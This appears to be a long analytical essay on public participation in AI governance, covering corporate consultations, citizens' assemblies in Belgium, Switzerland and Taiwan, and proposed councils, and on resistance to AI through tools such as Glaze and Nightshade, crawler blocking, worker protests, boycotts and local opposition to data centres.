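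| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of many subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine kinds | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Helpfulness, by human raters | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Harmlessness, by human raters | Slightly worse | Slightly better, only just significantly |

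The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and the model trained on it scored noticeably lower for disability bias. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the moon landing was faked. Its answers to political survey questions matched the opinions of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well than the other model's did, probably because it declined to take a side more often.

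The experiment shows that developers can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the model follows those principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that. They also didn't specify what the model should do when principles conflict, which is where people tend to disagree most.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method largely addresses this objection for the two groups the software found, but it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. The more serious weakness is that participants voted alone and heard no experts, so the result reflects what they already thought.

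Claude itself changed very little. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published an entirely new constitution. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that a small internal team wrote this one too, with advice from outside experts and from Claude, but not from the tens of millions of people who use it. In 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of these users, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Their answers are useful, but a company would want them for commercial reasons anyway.

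### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. It said from the start that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

OpenAI later ran its own surveys about the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller study, again with about 1,000 people, who lived in 19 countries and could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

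An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so the 80 per cent figure may partly reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

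Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists new wording on political content among the changes and reports that OpenAI deferred requests for tailored political messages and erotica. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees no harm in one persuasive message may feel differently about ten million. But the company never went back to ask participants about use at that scale, or whether its final wording matched what they meant.

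The visible result was some new wording in a document that guides training. OpenAI did not report how much its chatbot's answers changed.

In 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two smaller forums on AI chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has grown into a joint effort by several companies. He also concedes that companies and governments treated many early experiments as "nice to have" and kept them away from the people making decisions.

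### The Belgian and Swiss assemblies

Belgium held one of the first national assemblies on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and agreed on nine messages about the place of AI in Europe. The government intended these messages to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. Negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the assembly came too late to shape them, though it could still influence how officials carried out the law.

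The Swiss assembly of November 2025 had no official sponsor. The AI centre at EPFL, one of the two universities behind the open model Apertus, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how they chose the members:

- The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland.
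- 734 people, about one in ten, answered a questionnaire.
- 177 of those said they could attend for four days.
- A weighted draw picked 40 of the 177, adjusting each volunteer's chances so that the group would resemble the population.

The weighting corrected some of the bias from relying on volunteers. University graduates were 49 per cent of the volunteers but 38 per cent of the final group. One person in forty was willing to spend two weekends discussing AI, and the weighting couldn't correct for whatever made these people willing.

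On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two members of parliament and listed the issues that mattered to them. On the second, they narrowed the issues to five and drafted 20 proposals, without using AI. The proposals included a new federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by people, a right for authors to keep their work away from AI, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. Much of the exercise's value may lie in these proposals, because nobody had told members to think about taxes or labels.

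Members rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the professor who introduced them to AI came from the EPFL AI Center, and one of the members' proposals asked the government for lasting funding for EPFL and Apertus. Members also came to view AI more favourably, whereas the recruited groups in Britain's GM debate grew more worried about risks as they learned more. The Swiss members may have found the evidence encouraging, but that would be easier to believe if the host had no stake in AI research.

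Before the assembly met, 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent who trusted technology companies. Members might therefore have wanted to fund EPFL whoever had hosted and taught them.

The final report records no reply from any authority. The only commitments it contains are to publicise the proposals and to look for ways to bring them into future debates.

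### A European panel and a Taiwanese law

The European Commission asked about 150 people from all 27 member states for advice on "democratic resilience". They finished a three-month panel in November 2026 and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, The Brussels Times reported. AI was one of many topics, along with social media, citizenship education, inequality and preparing for crises. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, but it did not commit to accepting any of them or to giving reasons for rejecting them.

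An assembly in Taiwan addressed a narrower question and had much more effect. In 2024 the digital ministry wanted to stop scammers from using AI to fake celebrities' endorsements in online advertisements. It sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose about 450 volunteers, who discussed the problem online in small groups. They backed measures such as making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and share liability for losses. Within months the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that placed similar duties on platforms. Tang, the minister at the time, argues in *Who controls AI* (2026) that people felt differently about this assembly because they were setting the goal instead of sending in feedback.

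Tang has an interest in presenting the assembly as a success, and the ministry had already decided to act against the scams. Still, as in Cambridge in 1976, the question was narrow and the body that asked it was ready to use the answer. Legislators also risked little by agreeing, because almost nobody in Taiwan supported scams that used fake celebrities.

Rose credits Taiwan's experiments in public participation, including assemblies and websites, with raising trust in government from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. But Taiwan also changed its governing party and handled the start of the Covid pandemic very well in those years, so the experiments probably deserve only part of the credit.

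### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Campaigners wanted people outside governments, companies and expert bodies to have a formal part in it. Around the time of the meeting, Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition with a temporary secretariat at the British group Connected by Data, published plans for communities to hold their own assemblies on AI and for a global assembly to feed into the UN's discussions. The coalition's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Ugandan Women in AI and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India.

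At the end of July the coalition submitted recommendations for the next dialogue, due in New York in 2027. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The coalition so far has organisers and a method, but the UN has not promised to do anything with what the assemblies say.

In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote that earlier public discussions of AI had lacked a strategy for dealing with power. They placed their hopes in a Global Citizens' Assembly, which was still being set up and was due to address climate change first.

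### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore published two linked proposals in 2026. The first, in August, was for a global consultation in three stages. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the draft.

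Landemore acknowledges that the chatbot users in the first stage don't represent humanity, and that a model summarising their answers may distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found some models gave more secular or individualist answers than any society in a survey of 88 countries. She thinks a flawed draft now is better than none, since the later stages could correct it. That is reasonable if the later stages happen, but if they don't, the companies could present a draft written by their own products as the will of the people.

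In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) argue that a citizens' assembly could help developers do this. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each hunter would rather share the stag but goes after the hare if he doubts the others will stay.

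Some invented numbers show what follows from this. They give the value to one laboratory of each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

If the laboratory thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better whenever *p* is above two-thirds. Nobody has to force the laboratory to slow down, but it needs good evidence that its rival will too. Suppose instead that a lead over a rival who slows down is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than 4*p*, so the laboratory does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

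The argument therefore depends on whether companies and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead of their own. The company heads say they would, but the governments have given less sign of it. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece from the campaign group Eumans, reports that President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and that his adviser David Sacks told laboratories they were free to slow down by themselves. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei himself said that companies in democratic countries could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed.

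Landemore and Tang say the hunters need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but the companies would hire the evaluators and define the risks they look for, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An assembly that represented the world and owed nothing to any company or state might be more believable.

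Such an assembly could define a safe pace and judge publicly whether anybody had exceeded it. It couldn't detect a hidden training run, so it would depend on the evaluators for its facts. Its independence would also be hard to secure, because members from countries that punish dissent can't speak as freely as others. The proposal seems better suited to deciding what the parties should promise than to assuring each of them that the others are keeping the promise.

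No court exists to enforce the results either. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners cite but governments often violate. She suggests that anyone who refused to take part could lose access to joint research and chips. But the United States and a few companies, which an assembly would most need to restrain, control most of the chips.

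### A citizens' council for government contracts

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) bases its proposal on the US government's existing purchases of AI. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. The council would pick three constitutions, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of them.

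Council members would choose among constitutions submitted by AI companies, research groups or any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the government's testing body, would check each proposed constitution for gaps and test how models trained on it behave. A company could ignore the council if it gave up the contracts.

The plan's main strength is that members would make decisions. It also would not force any company to adopt a constitution, which makes it easier to defend in court. Rose supports this kind of council as a step from public input to public oversight.

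The standard's force depends on how much the contracts are worth. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies for up to $200 million each. The maximum for one company is about 0.3 per cent of the roughly $70 billion a year that OpenAI was reportedly earning by September 2026. A company that disliked all three constitutions could afford to turn down a contract. Frazier expects other large customers to adopt the same standard, which would greatly increase the pressure, but they might care more about price.

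Council members would also depend heavily on CAISI, which would vet their training materials, assess the candidates and recommend when to reconsider a choice. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has been renamed twice and is still part of the Commerce Department, under a political appointee. Arnstein would have wanted the council to have money for its own experts. It would need them because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model follows its constitution, and a company might win a contract by training a model on the right document even if the model's answers barely changed.

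### The cases on Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's ladder suits these cases well, though placing each of them on it is a matter of judgement.

| Case | People | Rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | 1,002 | 4. Consultation | The company ran an experiment and kept one principle |
| OpenAI's grants | Ten teams | 4. Consultation | The company said in advance that results would not bind it |
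| OpenAI's survey of 2025 | About 1,000 | 4. Consultation | Internal reviewers chose which changes to make |
| Meta's forums | From about 1,000 to 6,500 | 4. Consultation | Members discussed more, but the company still decided |
| Belgian panel | 60 | 5. Placation | A government asked for advice and could ignore it |
| EPFL assembly | 40 | 4. Consultation | Members set the agenda, but no authority had asked |
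| Taiwanese assembly | About 450 | 5, close to 6. Partnership | Advice only, but the ministry acted on it |
| European panel | About 150 | 5. Placation | The Commission said proposals would inform its work |
| Landemore's assembly (proposed) | Not settled | 5. Placation | Moral authority without enforcement |
| Frazier's council (proposed) | 100 | 7. Delegated power | A binding choice, but only over some federal purchases |

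Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much control citizens have over the outcome, and members of the EPFL assembly had almost none. The ranking is a little unfair to them because they had more freedom to choose their subject than participants in any other process in the table.

### Objections and replies

Critics often say that whoever organises an assembly decides what it will conclude. OpenAI chose the prompts in its survey, and a person who can only rank four answers can't reply that the chatbot shouldn't discuss the matter. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members choose the issues, as EPFL did, but they then risk getting 20 proposals that no particular official has to answer. Taiwan's ministry set the question and produced a law. It is probably better for an official to set a narrow question that she has promised to act on, as long as members may add to it and call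 their own experts.

Timing is another way to control the agenda. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and global warming as a problem for later. Officials might have cited its conclusions for decades. An assembly on AI held this year could make the same kind of mistake, so it needs a set date to meet again.

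The second complaint is that the advice is not binding, and the table mostly supports it. Defenders say that advice can still change what politicians find acceptable. That happens more easily when somebody keeps pressing the point after the assembly ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on short-lived assemblies and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Experience in American cities in the 1960s supports this, since residents who won a share of power nearly always did so by organising and demanding it.

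Some people oppose giving assemblies binding power. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book on replacing elected politicians, accuses her of trying to save democracy by removing what makes it democratic. Voters couldn't remove 150 people chosen by lot the way they can remove a bad legislator. This is a good argument against letting an assembly govern alone, but a weaker one against Frazier's council, which Congress could set up, overrule or abolish.

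Deliberation is also slow. The European panel took three months, whereas in June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and let them back within three weeks. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of assemblies, answers that existing panels can reconvene quickly and that several can work at once on different subjects. Reconvening a panel saves time on recruitment, but members still have to learn about the new problem, and people with jobs or small children can't attend an emergency session at short notice.

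A better reply is to give assemblies decisions that are not urgent, such as how much risk to accept. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another forum post, proposes that they also judge afterwards whether officials behaved properly. In an emergency, officials have to act, but within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance. For example, an assembly might decide that the government may take a model offline for two weeks on secret evidence, but must then publish its reasons or restore the model. If such a rule had existed in June, Anthropic's customers would at least have known how long they might have to wait.

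For most countries, the hardest objection to answer is the last one, that forty people in Lausanne can't give orders to a laboratory in San Francisco. Taiwan got around this by making rules for foreign platforms that sell advertising there, and a large market such as the European Union can do the same for AI models. A small country takes a bigger risk because the company may stop serving it. Even the EU could not make Meta license the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 to its residents. Such rules also apply only to what a company sells. Swiss citizens could persuade their government to require a label on AI products, but the government could not delay a training run in Texas.

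## Refusal, protest and technical resistance to AI, 2018 to 2026

A training run in Texas needs Texan land and electricity, so people who live there can delay it in a way that Swiss citizens can't. AI developers also need workers, customers, and text and pictures for training, all of which citizens supply and can sometimes withhold. The effect depends largely on whether the developer can find another supplier. It also matters whom the resisters answer to, since nobody could remove the people who picked targets for Anonymous.

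In *AI countergovernance* (2023), the Canadian researcher Blair Attard-Frost calls organised resistance of this kind counter-governance. The term comes from Rikki Dean, a scholar of participation, who defines it as "citizen opposition or contestation constituted with a direct and formal relation to power". Participatory design projects invite people to help improve an AI system, whereas counter-governance starts when members of a community believe the institutions in charge have failed them. They then organise against those institutions with petitions, strikes, audits and public meetings. Computer Weekly (2026) explains that giving up chatbots to protect one's privacy counts as counter-governance only if it is part of a wider effort to change how AI is governed. This distinction usefully separates political action from personal preference, but it doesn't settle whether the organisers represent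 the community.

### Pictures that mislead a model

Anyone with a small collection of an artist's pictures can fine-tune an image generator to imitate her style. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, is designed to prevent this. It alters a picture so that people see almost the same image but a model trained on it learns a different style. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage models trained on pictures without permission, for instance by making them confuse dogs with cats.

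The tool's designers reported in *Glaze* (2023) that it made imitations much less successful, and that artists would accept fairly large changes to their work in return for this protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) describes a tougher test, in which people compared imitations based on protected pictures with imitations based on unprotected ones. If Glaze had no effect, each kind would win about half the time. The imitations based on protected pictures won 30 per cent of the comparisons even when the researchers did not try to defeat the tool. With the researchers' best countermeasure, the figure for the median artist was 40 per cent. When they tried four countermeasures and kept the best result, protection made no detectable difference for most artists.

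Glaze's designers had claimed that imitators using countermeasures would succeed at most 10 per cent of the time. They had asked people whether an imitation was successful, whereas the later test asked which of two was better, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the later test is the better guide to what a determined imitator can do. Imitators can also wait, because artists can't recall pictures that other people have already copied, and a countermeasure invented next year will work on all of them. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, which recognised pictures treated with Nightshade more than 99 per cent of the time and could remove much of the treatment.

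One artist's refusal hardly affects a company training a general image model, because it has billions of other pictures. But someone who wants to copy a particular living painter has no source except that painter's work, so a tool that deters lazy imitators may be worth having. An artist doesn't need anyone's permission to alter her own pictures. Nightshade is a little harder to defend because, if it works, it also harms some users of the model who copied nothing.

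### Keeping crawlers out

AI companies gather web pages with crawlers, programs that visit one page after another and copy what they find. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a file with instructions, but crawlers can ignore it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for access, estimated that AI bots ignored these files in about 13 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit gains business from the problem, which is a reason to treat its estimate with some caution.

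Other tools actively obstruct crawlers. Some try to recognise them and turn them away. Some make each visitor's browser do a small calculation, which a single reader won't notice but which takes a lot of computing power for a program requesting millions of pages. Others lead crawlers into an endless maze of worthless pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

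Public archives had particular reason to want such tools. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mainly because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which take fewer resources to serve because copies are stored nearby, while crawlers request everything. In a survey that year by the GLAM-E Lab, which works with museums and libraries, 39 of 43 institutions had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed AI crawlers. Some institutions' sites had gone down. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

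Blocking works best against companies that identify their crawlers honestly. Others can disguise theirs as ordinary readers, so site owners have to keep adjusting their defences. A small museum may have nobody to do this. Even a perfect block would not remove the copies that companies already hold. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within about a year, site owners had put 28 per cent of the most important sources in one widely used dataset off limits. Restrictions like these probably hurt a new developer more than an established one. Large publishers can use a refusal to negotiate a licence fee, but a blogger has little bargaining power.

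Some of this resistance also harms people it is not aimed at. Several newspapers have restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, because they feared that AI companies would collect their articles there. Historians lose those records too, and they had no say in the decision.

### The Llama leak

In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, taking something from the company rather than withholding something from it. Outsiders quickly made the model more useful.

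On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a version they had fine-tuned to follow instructions for less than $600. They had Meta's permission to use the weights, but people with leaked copies could repeat the work. Meta asked websites to remove material that helped people download the model, but this did not affect the copies already made. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse.

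A month later Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. The leak may have encouraged this by showing how much unpaid work outsiders would do on a Meta model. But Meta had published research models before and had commercial reasons to weaken rivals that sold closed models, so it might have published Llama 2 anyway.

As an act of disclosure, the LLaMA leak differed from Snowden's. Snowden revealed what an agency was doing and explained his reasons under his own name. The leaked weights contained little information about Meta's conduct, and the leaker has never publicly explained the decision or taken responsibility for it. The method is also hard to repeat, because LLaMA leaked after Meta had given copies to many outsiders, which the developer of a closed model doesn't do.

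### Project Maven and "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Google replied that the work was not for offensive use. About a dozen employees resigned. In June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. The company also published principles that month that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

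Attard-Frost counts this as a victory, though a short-lived one because Google later took on other military work. Attard-Frost overstates the victory by saying that the planned surveillance system was scrapped. The employees ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

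"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company staff signed in July 2026, addressed the pace of the whole industry. Google could let a contract lapse on its own, but a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind. Landemore and Tang compare this problem to a stag hunt. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to Amodei's and Altman's support for a slowdown that September, because the attack on Hugging Face had given executives a different reason for caution. The firmest promise since then is to let outside evaluators into the companies, which does not by itself slow AI development.

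Senior AI researchers are about as hard to replace as any workers in the world, which ought to give them great influence. But researchers who sign a letter withhold no labour unless they are prepared to stop work, and many would lose valuable shares by leaving. Developers could also hardly do without people to label training data, but those workers are easier to replace. In February 2025, 339 Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association to seek better pay and recognition, Computer Weekly reports, but developers can buy the same work in the Philippines or Venezuela.

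Hollywood's screenwriters had a stronger position in 2023 because their union, the Writers Guild of America, covered nearly every writer the studios wanted to hire. After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI or to treat AI output as source material, a classification that might have reduced writers' pay. The contract did not prohibit training AI on members' scripts, but it preserved the guild's right to argue that this was unlawful. The guild's leaders are elected, and 99 per cent of those who voted approved the deal, whereas the staff who signed the Google letter spoke only for themselves. That is a good basis for refusing to do a job but a weaker one for deciding what a country's army should have. However, the writers were bargaining with companies that use AI, not with its developers.

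### The boycott of ChatGPT

The US government broke with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, on 27 February 2026, the Pentagon replaced it with OpenAI, which agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The QuitGPT campaign was already asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and the deal brought it many more supporters. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans.

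The jump in removals was large relative to the small number on a normal day, and people who deleted the app may still have used the website. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI evidently found other customers, since its annualised revenue reportedly more than tripled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. The quick change to the contract suggests the boycott hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its income, though criticism from staff and the press may have mattered just as much.

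Accountability is simple in a boycott, because each person stops using the service without taking it away from anyone else. Many of these boycotters moved to another AI company, so they were choosing between developers more than refusing AI.

### Opposition to data centres

A data centre needs a site, and usually a permit and a connection to the electricity grid. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* puts the total for all of 2025 at about $156 billion. Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) reports that opponents blocked another $68 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2026. Local governments also began passing moratoriums,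 or temporary bans. A survey cited in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026) found 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025.

These totals make the opposition look more effective than it was, because developers announce far more than they build. Rystad Energy expects 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030 to arrive in that period (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in the places with moratoriums and found that the bans were likely to delay only three, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned there. Most of the bans applied to the wrong site or permit, or came at the wrong time. The count left out a pause on permits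 in Texas.

Project Blue, a data centre planned near Tucson, Arizona, survived a defeat at the city council. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build the $3.6 billion complex on 290 acres of desert outside the city. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell Beale the land. Beale also needed the city to annex the site so that it could use the city's recycled water for cooling. Residents crowded into public meetings to object to the project's demand for water and power and to the secrecy around the deal. On 6 August the city council voted 7–0 against annexation.

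Beale stayed in the county and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. It then made an agreement with the local electricity company, and state regulators approved the deal in December. The opponents had saved a lot of water but had not stopped the project. People living near the site were outside the city limits and could not vote in Tucson's council elections.

### The November votes and a deal in Virginia

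On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures, and that nearly 80 per cent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, chose restrictions. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

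Residents who win a binding vote have a power to decide that few people in Anthropic's or OpenAI's consultations had. But many of the measures were fairly mild. A common one capped a data centre's power demand at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions last only 180 days. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (The New Republic, 2026) describes a stricter measure in Kansas, which bans for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and can be reversed only by another public vote. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centres may also now command higher rents because they face less new competition (National Law Review), so the votes may have made some of the industry's biggest owners richer.

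Residents sometimes got more from negotiation. Amazon had paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia. The county has more than 200 data centre buildings and gets about 39 per cent of its budget from taxing them. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reports that Amazon dropped its plan to build four more on the campus after widespread opposition. In October it agreed never to put a data centre on the land, to use most of it for housing and other development, and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million. The county's elected board could credibly threaten a long legal fight over what the zoning allowed, and Amazon still had other sites.

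### The Texas pause

Opposition from both parties in Texas persuaded Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, to restrict new data centres. In August 2026 he ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre waiting to connect, and stopped new connections until the audit was finished. In September he told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator suspended them and shut down its automatic filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a report from The Texas Tribune.

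Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. Two weeks later, while he was still in office, the regulator started issuing permits again. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. ERCOT had collected answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects but had not published its findings, which were due on 10 December, so residents could not see what justified the change. The pause on grid connections was still in force in late November.

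A statewide pause is harder to avoid than a town's because a developer can't escape it by moving to the next county. But Rystad Energy estimates that Hinojosa's moratorium, if it lasted until September 2027, would delay only about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 per cent of the capacity Rystad expects nationally by 2030. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is in buildings that are already under construction or have a roof. Ordinary building delays will hold up far more capacity than the moratorium would.

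### Does refusal only move the project?

The Tucson case supports the objection that local refusal sends a data centre elsewhere without reducing the amount of AI in the world. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) similarly argues that frontier development will continue whatever any one country decides. The institute has received very large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds AI data centres, but US figures so far mostly support its claim.

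Many opponents of a data centre would not mind if it were built elsewhere. Someone who wants to protect her town's water has succeeded if the data centre moves to a wetter place or returns with a different cooling system. Relocation is a much bigger problem for people who hope to slow AI development by blocking buildings one at a time. They would need enough places to refuse at once that developers ran short of alternatives, and companies can also look for sites abroad.

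Opponents have had more success in changing the terms on which data centres get power. Virginia will require new data centre customers to commit to paying for power for 14 years and to put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security, or up to $150 million for a 100-megawatt centre. Rystad Energy thinks that rules of this kind, which have support in both parties, will last longer and matter more than the pauses, mainly by discouraging speculative projects. They are also harder than pauses to avoid by moving to another state, because states with over half of the planned capacity already have some version of them. The rules also suit the largest companies, which can afford the security.

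Moving a project also gives it to another community. Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the United States, and its residents had the time, lawyers and elected officials to turn Amazon away. Capital B traces much of today's opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site, and reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. If well-organised places keep refusing, more data centres may go to towns whose residents hear about the plan only after the council has approved it.
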